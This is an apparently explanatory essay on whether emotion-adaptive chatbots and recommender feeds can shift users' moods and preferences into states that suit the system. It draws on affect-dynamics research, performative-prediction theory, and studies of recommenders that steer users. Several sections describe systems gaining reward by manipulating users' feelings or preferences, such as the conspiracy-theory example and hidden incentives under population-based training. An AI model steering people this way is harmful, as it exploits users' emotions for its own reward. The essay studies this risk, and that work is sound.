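# How AI Systems That Respond to Emotion Change Their Users' Emotional States

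## What the question asks

An emotion-adaptive system is a computer program that estimates how its user feels and changes what it says or shows accordingly. Some voice assistants, companion chatbots, tutoring programs and recommendation feeds now do this. The question is whether regular use of such a system can push people toward lasting emotional states that suit the system, whether or not those states are good for them.

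A person in low mood talks to a chatbot every evening. The person types short, flat sentences, and the chatbot answers gently, in the same subdued tone. The conversations feel right, so they last an hour and the person keeps coming back. Two months later, the conversations are still subdued. The chatbot may have only kept the person company through a bad spell that would have lasted two months anyway. It may have made the spell easier. Or the matching tone may have helped keep the person's mood low. The transcripts would look much the same in each case, so we should spell out what would have to be true for the third explanation to be right.

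### How feelings carry over

Psychologists use the word affect in several ways. Here it means how a person feels at a given moment. Psychologists usually describe it on two scales, valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is) and arousal (how calm or stirred up the person is). Panic and gloom are both unpleasant, but panic is high in arousal and gloom is low. *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (Hasan and Bunescu, 2025) separates emotions, which are brief, intense responses to something in particular, from moods, which are diffuse, last longer, and influence what a person notices and does.

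Each person also has an emotional baseline, the level of affect to which they tend to return when nothing in particular is happening. The psychological model DynAffect, which *Dynamics of affect modulation in neurodevelopmental disorders (DynAMoND)* summarizes, treats this level as an attractor that draws affect back after each disturbance, more strongly in some people than in others. Persistence is how much of a feeling carries over from one moment to the next. Researchers mostly call it inertia, and the idea behind their estimates fits in one line:

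affect now = baseline + φ × (affect a few hours ago − baseline) + the effect of whatever has happened since

With φ near 0, a person is back to normal by the next measurement. With φ near 1, recovery is slow.

In *What happens at night?*, Lücke, Scott and colleagues (2025) estimated this carry-over in 254 adults from the Bronx, who rated their feelings on a phone five times a day in two-week stretches. For negative affect, it averaged 0.28 across the usual daytime gap of 2.6 hours and 0.19 from the evening to the next morning. The overnight figure is much larger than the roughly 0.001 that would have remained if feelings had kept fading at the daytime rate. So a change in mood in the evening does seem to last into the next day. Someone who ends the day one point gloomier than usual, on a ten-point scale, wakes up about a fifth of a point gloomier.

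But that trace is small and doesn't accumulate. After four more daytime gaps at 0.28 each, roughly a thousandth of the original point is left by the following evening. On these averages, a chatbot that acts only through ordinary carry-over starts almost from nothing every night. For two months of subdued evenings to have a lasting effect, something else would have to change, most plausibly the baseline itself. The numbers can't rule that out, because the model Lücke and colleagues used gives each day its own average level, so a slow drift over weeks would show up there and not in φ. Daytime carry-over also varied between people and was stronger in those who reported more stress.

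### Systems that respond to feelings

*The Machine Can Say It but Cannot Hear It* (Argasiński, 2026) describes the most ambitious emotion-adaptive systems as closing an "affective loop," in which the system keeps inferring the user's emotional state and delivers events meant to move it into a desired range. A tutoring system might aim for engagement, a therapy app for calm, and a training simulator for realistic stress.

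Many emotion-adaptive systems have no such target. Google's *Gemini Live API overview*, the documentation for a service developers use to build voice agents, lists an "affective dialog" feature that adapts style and tone to match the user's expression. Both conversational models generally available through the service support it. This is mirroring, or answering in the user's emotional tone. Conversation records give some idea of how common mirroring is in real chats.

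Matching a user's sad tone does not necessarily prolong their sadness. *Closing the Affective Loop* (Pang, Kennington and Kawahara, 2026) tested a robot that followed the user's emotional tone more closely than a plain version did. After a user made a negative remark, their next remark was less negative every time with this robot, compared with 72 percent of the time with the plain version. This is weak evidence, because the pilot had only five participants, who spent five minutes with each version, and the result covers only the change from one remark to the next.

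Feeds use recommender systems, programs that choose which songs, videos or posts a person sees next. They do this mostly by predicting from past behaviour what that person will play, watch or click. Spotify says publicly that searching, listening, skipping and saving are among the actions that shape a listener's "taste profile". It also lists language, rough location, other users' habits and the characteristics of the songs. None of these is an emotion, but behaviour can indicate one. Fortune (2021) reported that Ziad Sultan, then Spotify's senior director of product, said people give their playlists names like "My Sad Ballads". Sultan said the company can use millions of such names to work out the emotion of a song and the emotional state of the person playing it.

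TikTok's "For You" feed, a personalized stream of short videos, can fill with videos about mental health based on what a user watches and skips. For Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), a researcher set up three accounts in France for invented 13-year-olds, watched posts about sadness or mental health twice, skipped everything else, and liked and shared nothing. Within 15 to 20 minutes, according to Northeastern University's *TikTok still delivering self-harm and suicidal content in France, Northeastern research finds*, all three feeds consisted almost entirely of videos related to mental health, and up to half of the videos were depressive. TikTok replied that the researchers had built the experiment to reach a predetermined result, and that 95 percent of what the automated accounts saw had nothing to do with self-harm. That figure is a reasonable response on self-harm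 but a weaker one on sadness, because the 95 percent could include sad videos that don't involve self-harm.

The test also doesn't establish Amnesty International's allegation that TikTok infers users' emotional state from what they watch and for how long, because a feed that tracked only an interest in sad videos would have behaved the same way. And the accounts had no moods, so the test didn't measure how the feed affects a person's mood.

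### What "stable" can mean

Someone who describes the chatbot user's mood after two months as stable could mean that it has reached a resting point, a state that the user and the system settle into by acting on each other and return to after a disturbance. Mathematical models show when such points exist. For example, a good day at work lifts the user's mood and the chatbot's replies become a little more cheerful in response, but within a few evenings both return to the earlier subdued tone. Because this state depends on both the user and the chatbot, it may disappear if the chatbot is taken away.

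They could instead mean a narrower range of feeling. The average may stay the same while the swings around it shrink. Researchers usually measure the swings by the standard deviation of a person's own ratings, as *Contribution of Emotion Dynamics to Adolescent Psychosocial Well-Being* explains. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, call this possibility "affective flattening" and suggest that users might adapt their emotional expression to the agreeable, non-confrontational manner of AI systems. Flatter expression is not quite the same as flatter feeling, so a study would have to measure both.

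Or they could mean a lasting change in baseline, so that the person returns to a lower or higher level than before, with or without the chatbot. This is the strongest claim, and only measurements taken when the person is not using the system can support it. Evidence for one kind of stability is not evidence for another. *Everyday State Attachment*, a paper on how people's feelings of attachment vary from day to day, uses simulated people to illustrate that baseline, variability and persistence can each change while the other two stay the same.

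None of this is bad in itself. A person who recovers from depression and stays recovered has reached a new stable state, which is a good outcome. Some designers aim for that. *Significant Other AI* (2025), a proposal for a companion system, describes a module that predicts where a user's feelings are heading and chooses among strategies such as validation, reframing and gentle challenge. The goal is long-term "emotional homeostasis" and resilience.

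*Emotional Inertia is Associated with Lower Well-Being* starts from the idea that emotions exist to change with events and with a person's efforts to manage them, so a flat mood, in which emotions are highly persistent, may mean that they no longer respond to either. The evidence linking persistence to illness is mixed. Lücke and colleagues found no significant difference in persistence between people with more and fewer symptoms of depression. A mood that depends on a chatbot can look healthier than a flat one, because it is steady and even pleasant as long as the chatbot is there. Denton and colleagues warn that an AI companion's seemingly unlimited affirmation may lower a user's tolerance for disagreement and delayed reassurance from other people. They also cite evidence that companions improve the well-being of users who already have a moderate social network.

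Users may be poor judges of which kind of stability they have. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, use the term "affective self-alienation" for a gradual process in which a person's emotional responses come to reflect the system's influence rather than the person's own history of valuing things. The harm doesn't come from any single reply, and the new responses may feel authentic. This possibility seems coherent, but if a user's contentment is no evidence against self-alienation, the claim becomes very hard to refute, and anyone who makes it needs some measurement other than asking the user.

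### The four conditions

For the worry to be right, four things must all hold:

1. The system detects affect, either directly (from a face, a voice or words) or through behaviour that stands in for it.
2. Its response depends on the affect it detects.
3. The response changes the person's feelings beyond the moment.
4. Something favours the states that the system handles well.

A system handles a state well if users in that state give it high scores on whatever its developers measure, such as ratings, time spent or return visits. If any one of the conditions is missing, the worry becomes a different one. A sad film can leave a person low for days, but it cannot adjust to the viewer. A chatbot whose effects fade within hours can hold someone in a state only through constant use. And if nothing favours particular states, a chatbot may still do people good or harm, but the direction of the effect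 will be unrelated to which states the system handles well.

Google's documentation and the TikTok test are relevant only to detection and response, the two conditions that are fairly easy to meet. The harder arguments are about lasting change and what favours it. The later sections test each kind of evidence against all four conditions.

### What could favour one state over another

No developer has to intend a gloomy user for the last condition to hold. Much of the argument about it turns on reward. A reward is a number that scores how well things have gone, and reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts itself toward the actions that brought more. The program usually maximizes a sum that stretches into the future,

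r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. How far ahead a system counts reward when it chooses what to do is its optimization horizon.

Schuchert and Holz (2026), in *Aura*, built a system of this kind. While a language model explains something, the system uses a webcam to classify the user's expression as engaged, confused, frustrated or bored. It can then switch, mid-answer, to an analogy, an example, a summary, simpler words or a sympathetic acknowledgement. The system receives a reward when the user appears engaged, a penalty for any of the other three states, and a small penalty for each intervention. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.95, a reward fourteen steps away counts about half as much as one now. The reward depends on the user's apparent state, not on whether the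 user has understood the explanation.

One route to the fourth condition is retraining on data that the system has already influenced. Suppose the developers of the evening chatbot retrain it every few months on users' ratings, and many of those ratings come from people who have grown used to subdued conversation and score it highly. The next version is a little better at subdued conversation and perhaps a little worse at everything else, and users then adapt to that version. None of this requires a version to predict its later effects on users. Such loops are common. On Spotify, for example, what people listen to shapes the recommendations, which presumably shape what people listen to next. A loop like this does not by itself favor any particular emotion.

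A system that plans for future reward can gain by moving a user now into a state that yields more reward later. Its optimization horizon, or how far ahead it plans, limits how much it can do this. Schuchert and Holz fitted their planner to conversations of one to twelve turns written by another language model. It can favour steering a bored user toward engagement within a session, but it cannot plan changes to someone's mood over a month. Commercial operators have reasons to use longer horizons. Denton and colleagues recount how recommender platforms moved from clicks toward longer-term measures such as retention (whether users keep coming back), though they endorse an earlier judgement that most of these systems remain myopic.

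Users can also do the favouring themselves, by returning to what suits their mood, even if the system learns nothing. In an experiment in *Enhancing Music Recommendation with User Mood Input*, a 2026 thesis, listeners gave higher average ratings to recommendations that took account of their reported mood than to those based on similarity alone. If something like that holds for conversation, users will turn to a chatbot that is good at subdued talk when they feel subdued, and to friends when they feel cheerful. But people don't always want something that matches their mood. Hasan and Bunescu mention relaxing music after a stressful day and an upbeat film for a boost, and choices like those would favour better moods.

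This last route is easy to confuse with selection, in which people who already feel a certain way use a system more. If people in a low mood talk to the chatbot more, low mood and heavy use will go together even if the chatbot doesn't change how they feel. The difference between the routes also affects which remedies work. A developer who shortens the optimization horizon to a single reply stops the planning, but retraining and users' own habits continue as before.

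## How a user and an adaptive system can settle into one state

A person and a chatbot can settle into a shared state just by responding to each other, even if no designer wanted it and the chatbot learns nothing from their conversations. The example below shows how this works. The example and its numbers are invented.

Let m be the user's mood relative to their emotional baseline, so that 0 is an ordinary mood for that person. Let a be the system's tone, positive when it is cheerful and negative when it is subdued. At each step, 60 percent of the mood carries over and the tone adds a fifth of its own value:

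next m = 0.6m + 0.2a

The system is mildly cheerful by default and adjusts its tone to the user's mood:

a = 0.5 + gm

Here g is the strength of mirroring. Putting the second rule into the first gives

next m = (0.6 + 0.2g)m + 0.1

The number in brackets is the share of any disturbance that remains after one step. The resting point, the mood that this rule leaves unchanged, is 0.1 ÷ (0.4 − 0.2g).

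| Mirroring (g) | Share of a disturbance left after one step | Resting point | Steps until half of it has faded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.25 | about 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | about 3.1 |
| 2 | 1.0 | none | never |

With g = 1, mirroring doubles the distance between the resting point and the baseline, and recovery takes more than twice as long. With g = 2, the mood rises by 0.1 at every step and never settles.

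The default tone determines the direction of the shift. If the default were −0.5, the resting points would be −0.25 and −0.5. If it were 0, the user would rest at their own baseline for any g from 0 up to 2, and mirroring would only slow recovery. So in this example mirroring can't create a low mood by itself, but it enlarges and prolongs one that has another cause, such as a negative default tone or a run of bad days.

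If the user stops using the system, the rule becomes next m = 0.6m and the mood soon returns to baseline. At the average daytime rate that Lücke and colleagues found, 0.6 of a feeling remains after about an hour, so one step of the rule represents about an hour. A user would have to come back roughly every waking hour to stay near 0.5.

### Why two resting points need a curve

A mood can't rise forever, because any mood scale has ends. If tomorrow's mood depends on today's without sudden jumps, such a scale has at least one resting point, where tomorrow's mood equals today's. On a square graph with today's mood along the bottom and tomorrow's up the side, an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must cross the diagonal, and the crossing is a resting point. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) retell this argument, which economists made in 1954 about public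 forecasts.

A straight line can cross the diagonal only once, unless it lies along it. Two stable resting points require a curve that crosses three times, so it must be shallow, then steep, then shallow again. The invented system has such a curve if its tone is 3m but can't go above 1 or below −1. Near m = 0, each step multiplies the mood by 1.2. Further out, the tone reaches its limit, and the mood settles at 0.5 if it started even slightly above 0, or at −0.5 if it started even slightly below. A single bad day can then move the user from 0.5 to −0.5, and the user stays there after the day is over.

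People may have a curve like this without any AI system. Touboul, Romagnoni and Schwartz (2017), in *On the Dynamic Interplay between Positive and Negative Affects*, built a model on the observation that depressed people react strongly to bad events and weakly to good ones, while for other people it is the reverse. In its simplest form, p is the share of a person's affect that is positive, and

rate of change of p = −p + λp² ÷ (1 + βp²)

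The first term represents the fading of positive affect, p. The second represents what good events add, which grows with p and then levels off. With λ = 4 and β = 3.5, p can settle at 0 or 0.77, and the dividing line between them is at 0.37. A series of bad events can push a person below that line, and the low state then persists after the events stop. In the fuller version of the model, the depressed state includes some positive affect.

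In this model, the resting points depend on the ratio of good events to bad ones and on how strongly each kind registers, so a chatbot that changed either could move the resting points or remove one. But the evidence for the model is thin. Touboul and colleagues compared it with the records of one man who had three courses of therapy over ten years and relapsed twice. During the first course, his share of positive affect rose from 0.34 and eventually settled at about 0.72. The model reproduces the general pattern, but data from one patient can't show that most people's moods have two resting points.

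Their model also suggests that a healthy mood need not be steady. When they assumed that people take time to absorb changes into their picture of themselves, the healthy state could become a slow oscillation. They suggest that this oscillating mood is more resistant to relapse than a rigid one.

### What retraining settles on

So far the system's rule has stayed fixed, but retraining changes it. The theory of this retraining loop is called performative prediction because the prediction changes what it predicts.

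Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, defined what it means for such a loop to settle. Let θ stand for the settings of a model, and D(θ) for the data that people produce once that model is in use. A loss is a measure of error, so lower is better. A model θ* is stable if, for every alternative θ,

average loss of θ* on D(θ*) ≤ average loss of θ on D(θ*)

A stable model performs at least as well as any other model on the data that its own use produces. Retraining on those data gives the same model again.

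The paper's example is a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the evening chatbot similarly predicts whether a user will welcome a gentle reply. On evenings when the user seems low, it puts the chance at 0.5 + θ, and the true chance is 0.7 + 0.2θ, because users partly come to want what the chatbot predicts they will want. On other evenings, these are the chances that the user will not welcome a gentle reply. Each retraining sets θ to 0.2 + 0.2 × the old θ, the same kind of rule as in the mood example. Starting from 0.2, θ goes to 0.24, then 0.248, and settles at 0.25, where the predicted and true chances are both 0.75.

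This convergence is guaranteed under certain conditions. The loss must have enough curvature to single out one best model, and its slope must change smoothly with the data. A small change in the model must also produce only a small change in the data, a property called low sensitivity. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

sensitivity × smoothness ÷ curvature < 1

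and that each round shrinks the remaining distance by at least that factor. If any of the assumptions fails, retraining may never settle.

A stable model may not be the best one, even by the developer's own measure. In the chatbot example, the lowest error comes from θ = 1/3. That model exaggerates, predicting 0.83 on low evenings when the true chance is only 0.77, but the exaggeration makes users more predictable, and the average squared error falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of predicting well, which are learning, which fits people as they are now, and steering, which moves them to where they are easier to predict. Retraining doesn't optimize for steering, because every round takes the latest data as given, but a system that plans ahead might.

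The gap can be much larger. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a case in which the stable model is the worst of all. With convenient numbers, each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so θ approaches 0. The loss of a model on its own data is −0.25θ², which is highest at 0. Convergence is smooth, and nothing in the data looks wrong. The paper compares stable models to echo chambers, where people hear their own ideas confirmed. Ratings from users who have grown used to subdued conversation could mislead developers in the same way. The loss in all these results is the developer's, so they don't show whether users are better off, even with the best possible model.

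Two results from 2026 extend the theory to stronger feedback. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that part of what people do doesn't depend on the model. For example, the time someone spends watching a video depends partly on its quality and partly on how prominently the platform displays it. Write s for the part that doesn't depend on the model and b for the strength of feedback:

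next prediction = s + b × current prediction

The stable prediction is s ÷ (1 − b). If b = 1, no stable prediction exists, just as there was no resting mood at g = 2. But if developers add a large enough penalty on extreme predictions, retraining converges however strong the feedback is. The resulting predictions are the wrong size, but they rank the videos correctly by quality.

Retraining is only guaranteed to preserve the ranking if feedback is equally strong for all replies. In another invented example, subdued replies have an underlying appeal of 1.0 and a feedback of 0.6, because people easily get used to them. Cheerful replies have an appeal of 1.2 and a feedback of 0.3. The stable predictions are 2.5 for subdued replies and 1.7 for cheerful ones, so retraining favours the style with less underlying appeal. This would be one way to meet the fourth condition without anyone planning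 it. A strong penalty can restore the order of underlying appeal. Hardt allows for uneven feedback and notes that the stable point is then no longer a simple rescaling of the underlying signal.

The other 2026 result concerns loops with no single stable model, which can arise when a system acts on a cutoff. Suppose a chatbot comforts users whenever it puts their chance of distress above one half, and that comfort always works. Users are then fine when it predicts distress and distressed when it doesn't, so if it is repeatedly retrained on the latest data, its predicted chance of distress swings between 0 and 1 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) uses the same example in abstract form and proves that a random mixture of successive models can still be stable, meaning that no single fixed model would have had a lower average loss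 on the data that the mixture produced. This holds for any learning method whose average shortfall against the best fixed model shrinks to zero over time, without any assumption about how people respond.

The guarantee applies to the models, but the users may never settle. If the developers of the comforting chatbot retrain it on all past data rather than only the latest, its prediction approaches one half while the user keeps alternating between distress and relief.

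### Recommenders that change what people like

The theory of retraining does not explain how users' responses arise. Work on recommender systems describes how each recommendation changes a person, though the change is usually in an interest or preference rather than a feeling.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) represents a user's interest in an item as a number that changes each time the user sees the item. It calls the interest degenerate if the number ends up arbitrarily far from where it started. In the strong form, the number goes to one extreme and stays there. This happens if each change has a limited size and, far enough from the middle, the average change is outward by at least some fixed amount, so that strong likes and dislikes both grow stronger on average.

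They then simulated a user whose interest in an item rose slightly after a click and fell slightly when the item was shown but not clicked. Five recommendation methods each showed five items at a time for 5,000 steps. Interests ran to extremes under all five, including random selection, which was by far the slowest. The fastest method always picked the items whose appeal could grow most quickly. The next fastest was given the user's exact current interests and showed the favourites. In this model, the user's reactions determine whether interests drift, and the recommender controls how fast. The researchers propose continually adding new items so that the system never has to show any one item indefinitely.

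A recommender doesn't have to know much about a person to change them in this way. In the model of Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, a user's preferences and each item are arrows of length 1. How much the user likes an item depends on the angle between the two arrows, from 1 when they point the same way to −1 when they are opposite. After each recommendation, the preference arrow p turns toward an item q that the user likes and away from one that the user dislikes:

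new p = p + η × (liking for q) × q, rescaled to length 1

Suppose η is 0.2 and the user starts out almost indifferent to an item, with a liking of 0.1. After ten showings the liking is 0.53, and after twenty it is 0.97. The system only needs to detect whether the user leans towards or against the item, and then it can show the same item over and over. Its total shortfall from perfect ratings stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs. The system has learned only one fact about each user and changed the rest of their preferences, although the ratings suggest it has an accurate picture of their tastes. Dean and Morgenstern call the resulting loss of variety "mode collapse".

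They also propose a different goal, keeping users' preferences close to where they began. Always showing the closest available item fails because the user slowly turns toward it, but a random mixture can succeed. If two items lie 30 degrees from the user's preference, one on each side, and the system shows each half the time, their pulls cancel. This requires a varied enough set of items, and the proof assumes that users become less sensitive to recommendations over time. The system must also know the original preferences, or infer them from reactions to recommendations that are already changing those preferences.

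This can happen even when a recommender does not model its influence on users. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analysed a system that treats users' preferences as fixed, although they shift toward whatever it shows. Under some conditions, the system still learned what users liked. But the less it experimented beyond its current best guesses, the more it could polarize them.

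### From preferences to moods

These models describe preferences, and they leave out how moods behave. Moods recover, they respond to events unrelated to the system, and the system observes them only in part. The results therefore don't show that an adaptive system will drive people to emotional extremes.

Recovery makes the largest difference. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, nothing pulls a preference back, so a user who stops seeing recommendations keeps the preference they had after the last one. A mood fades toward baseline within hours, so it doesn't meet the condition for strong degeneracy in Jiang and colleagues. In the invented example with g = 1, a user at m = 2 moves inward at the next step, down by 0.3 on average. Users at the extremes move outward only if g is above 2, when the feedback outweighs recovery. The runaway results therefore don't apply to mood at moderate levels of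 mirroring. The user's resting point still shifts, and the shift lasts as long as they keep using the system.

Dean and Morgenstern's model may still apply to what people want from a chatbot. A user's preference for subdued conversation could grow with exposure even while their mood returns to baseline every night. Boredom would work against this, but the model leaves it out, although Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people tire quickly of very similar content.

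Some emotional states can still last even when people tend to recover from them. In Touboul and colleagues' model, affect fades over time but has two resting points, because people's nonlinear reactions keep renewing whichever state they are in.

Quick recovery helps with retraining, because the basic theory assumes that people have no memory, so that the same model always produces the same data. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) drops this assumption and gives conditions under which retraining still converges. In its model, as Farina and Perdomo summarize it, the population moves a fixed fraction of the way toward its new response in each round, much as a mood moves toward its resting point. If developers retrain every few months and moods fade within a day, moods adjust to each version long before the next one, and the basic theory fits them well.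 It fits slow changes in baselines or habits less well. The result on mixtures of models holds for any kind of memory, but only because it guarantees nothing about where users end up.

Outside events add noise around the resting point. In the invented example, if events of the same typical size affect the user at every step, mirroring at g = 1 makes mood swings about a third wider than at g = 0, the opposite of the affective flattening that Denton and colleagues describe. A system that counteracted the user's mood (g = −1) would narrow the swings. If there are two resting points, events also determine when a person crosses from one to the other, so an observer might blame the system for a change triggered by a bad week at work. Events that don't depend on the system also give retraining something like Hardt's stable signal.

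The feedback loop is weaker when the system observes only part of the user's mood. If its estimate picks up half of the mood, mirroring set at 2 has the effect of mirroring at 1, and the mood settles where it otherwise would not. But partial observation also makes a shift harder to notice, because retraining uses ratings and behaviour, and a model can be stable on those measures while its users' baselines slowly change.

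The proposal to keep users where they began needs the most adjustment. It is reasonable to preserve a user's preferences at sign-up, but not their mood, because many people may first try a companion chatbot when they feel bad. Keeping them in that mood would prevent recovery. The system would have to protect each person's usual mood instead, which it can't determine from one conversation.

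## When a system gains by changing its users' feelings

A system that earns reward over many turns may earn more by changing how its users feel than by responding to the feelings they already have. The change in mood itself then raises the system's reward, whereas in mirroring and ordinary retraining it is a by-product.

The invented chatbot with g = 1 shows how this works. Write d for the fixed part of its tone, which has been 0.5 until now. The user's mood then follows

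next m = 0.8m + 0.2d

and settles at d. Suppose that at the start of each turn, before replying, the chatbot receives a payoff that depends on the user's mood:

payoff = 1 − (m − 1)²

The payoff is highest, at 1, when the user's mood is one point above baseline. At the resting mood of 0.5, the payoff is 0.75. A system that counts only the present turn's payoff gains nothing by changing the mood, because its reply can't change a payoff it has already received. A system that counts long-run payoffs raises its fixed tone to 1, which raises both the resting mood and the payoff to 1.

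The gain builds over a few turns. After the tone changes, the payoff rises to 0.84, then 0.90, then 0.93. If the extra cheerfulness irritated users a little, lowering the payoff by 0.1 per turn, the change would produce a net loss over three turns but a net gain over four.

This user ends up in a better mood and may be glad of it, but the direction of the change depends only on where the payoff peaks. If it peaked one point below baseline, the same calculation would set the tone to −1, and the user would settle one point below baseline. The timing of the payoff also matters. If the payoff came after the reply had taken effect, even a system that counts a single turn would gain by raising d to 3 for that turn, which would immediately move the user from 0.5 to 1.

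### Russell's argument about predictable users

The best-known version of this claim is about recommender systems. Russell (2023), a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* that systems trained to maximize clicks or engagement learn to manipulate users rather than to find suitable content for them. He reasons that such a system scores better when people's choices are predictable, so it gains by making them more predictable over a long period. He adds that people with extreme views and tastes are probably more predictable, which would lead to polarization even though the algorithm has no political leaning. In a later statement to the Senate, he said that recommenders gradually modify people's personalities as well as their preferences.

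A system that gains when its users' feelings are predictable would have an incentive to make their moods steady, but not necessarily good. A user who is low every evening is as easy to predict as one who is cheerful every evening, and both are easier to predict than someone whose mood swings. This incentive would therefore narrow the range of a user's feelings, whereas the payoff in the invented example shifts their average.

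Russell bases the claim on theoretical analysis and simulations, and says that social media companies' secrecy prevents the large-scale experiments that could test it. The logic is sound, but we can't tell from it how large the effect is. Changing people is slow and uncertain, and a recommender can often gain more by finding something they already like.

### How far ahead recommenders plan

The argument also applies only to systems that consider the later effects of their choices, and many recommenders barely do. According to the documentation xAI published with the code for X's "For You" feed, a model predicts how likely a user is to engage with each post, and the feed ranks posts by a weighted combination of those predictions. In *RecoMind*, Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025) describe traditional recommenders as "greedy one-step models" and say that reinforcement learning remains scarce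 on the largest platforms. A one-step recommender can still change its users, but it doesn't choose items to cause that change.

This objection is getting weaker. Ben Ayed and colleagues trained a planner on simulated sessions, using the existing one-step model to predict how users would react. In a live test on a video platform, the planner raised the number of videos watched for more than ten seconds by 15.8 percent. But it looked ahead only to the end of a session. The simulated user's general interests stayed fixed, and only the record of recent videos and reactions changed, so the planner had little opportunity to learn how to alter those interests.

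Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, has tried a recommendation system with a longer time horizon. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a test on a fifth of the users of the company's short-video feed in late 2024. Average watch time rose by 0.131 percent and weekly retention by 0.021 percent. Gains of that size matter commercially on such a large platform, but they are little evidence that the system has great power over its users. The test also cannot show whether the system found better videos or changed what people wanted.

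A system can also favour long-term effects without planning for them. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, explain that the image-sharing platform Pinterest finds it hard to train directly on whether people return, because returns are rare, delayed and hard to attribute to a particular recommendation. So they looked for behaviour within a session that predicts later use. Saving images and exploring related ones in depth predicted it well, but broad, shallow browsing did not once they allowed for how much a person had seen. They trained Pinterest's ranking models on the predictive signals, and live tests showed gains in engagement and retention.

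Such a system nominally has a short time horizon, but its designers have built a longer one into the reward. If users tended to come back sooner after subdued evenings, a chatbot trained on an equivalent signal would favour subdued replies whether or not they helped the user.

### Steering without a plan

A short horizon is also harder to guarantee than it looks. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that are supposed to optimise only for the present step. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behaviour. The theory of performative prediction describes the same feedback, but Krueger and colleagues asked when a learner would exploit it. For instance, a news recommender can become more accurate by predicting its readers better or by gaining readers who are easier to predict.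 They call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as if it weren't there, and revealed if the learner would act on it after enough training.

They built two very simple tests. In one, a program predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops being random on the next step. The program fails the test if it accepts a worse score now to make its later task easier.

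The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that a program plays against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating loses the program half a point now and gains it a full point on the next step. A program with γ set to 0, which gives later rewards no weight, should always defect. Cooperation counts as a failure here because it means the program is giving up reward now to improve its future circumstances.

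Plain learning methods almost always passed, but many failures appeared when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. This replacement favors learners with better results, and a learner gets better results when it has improved its own circumstances. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made failure more common.

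Failures occurred even when replacement happened after every step, so looking further ahead was not the only cause. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so cooperation coincides with high reward and looks better than it is. To check this, they ran Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, with γ at 0 and no outer loop. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time.

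Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender. Showing an article always increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers used the service more if the top article suited them. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate faster, and both the readership and the readers' interests changed faster. The readership usually shrank to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. This narrowing is selection, because it concerns who stays, while the change in interests is an induced shift. The researchers built both kinds of change into the simulation, so it shows only that the training method can speed them up.

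The proposed remedy is context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that none of them benefits later from its own earlier actions. In most settings, it reduced failures in the simple tests to near the level of plain learning, but it didn't work well in the news simulation.

These programs were tiny, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current systems. The point about outer loops is more relevant today. Suppose a company gives several versions of a chatbot to separate groups of users for a month and keeps the version with the best ratings. Even if developers trained every version on single replies, the comparison favours a version that has made its users easier to please.

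Later research, including Evans and Kasirzadeh's *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), studied recommenders that explicitly plan ahead. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues used records of past behaviour to forecast how a new recommender would change people's preferences, and tried penalizing unwanted changes. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning drove simulated users' preferences towards one spot, and a one-step recommender did the same to a lesser degree. The researchers noted that nobody had yet measured how much this happens in practice.

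### When the standard of judgement changes too

Calling a shift unwanted raises the question of who doesn't want it, since the user's judgement may have shifted as well. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a model for this problem. It has five parts:

- the possible states of the outside world, s;
- the person's possible cognitive states, θ, which cover anything that affects how the person judges events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions;
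- the system's possible actions, a;
- a rule that gives the chances of the next s and θ, given the current s and θ and the action;
- a reward function for each θ, which scores events as a person in that state would.

An ordinary reinforcement learning problem has one reward function. When a system can change its users' feelings, an action can change both the world and the standard by which a person judges the world, and the same person can score the same event differently in different cognitive states.

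In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob ordinarily scores each step at 10 if the system doesn't show him any and −100 if it does. Seeing them turns him into a believer, who scores each step at 100 with them and −100 without them. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his ordinary self.

Suppose Bob scores each step by his preferences at that moment, which is roughly how a recommender trained on clicks works. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 + 100 = 0, while leaving him alone scores 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30. Over any horizon longer than two steps, converting him to conspiracy theories gives the highest total.

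### Why no horizon is safe

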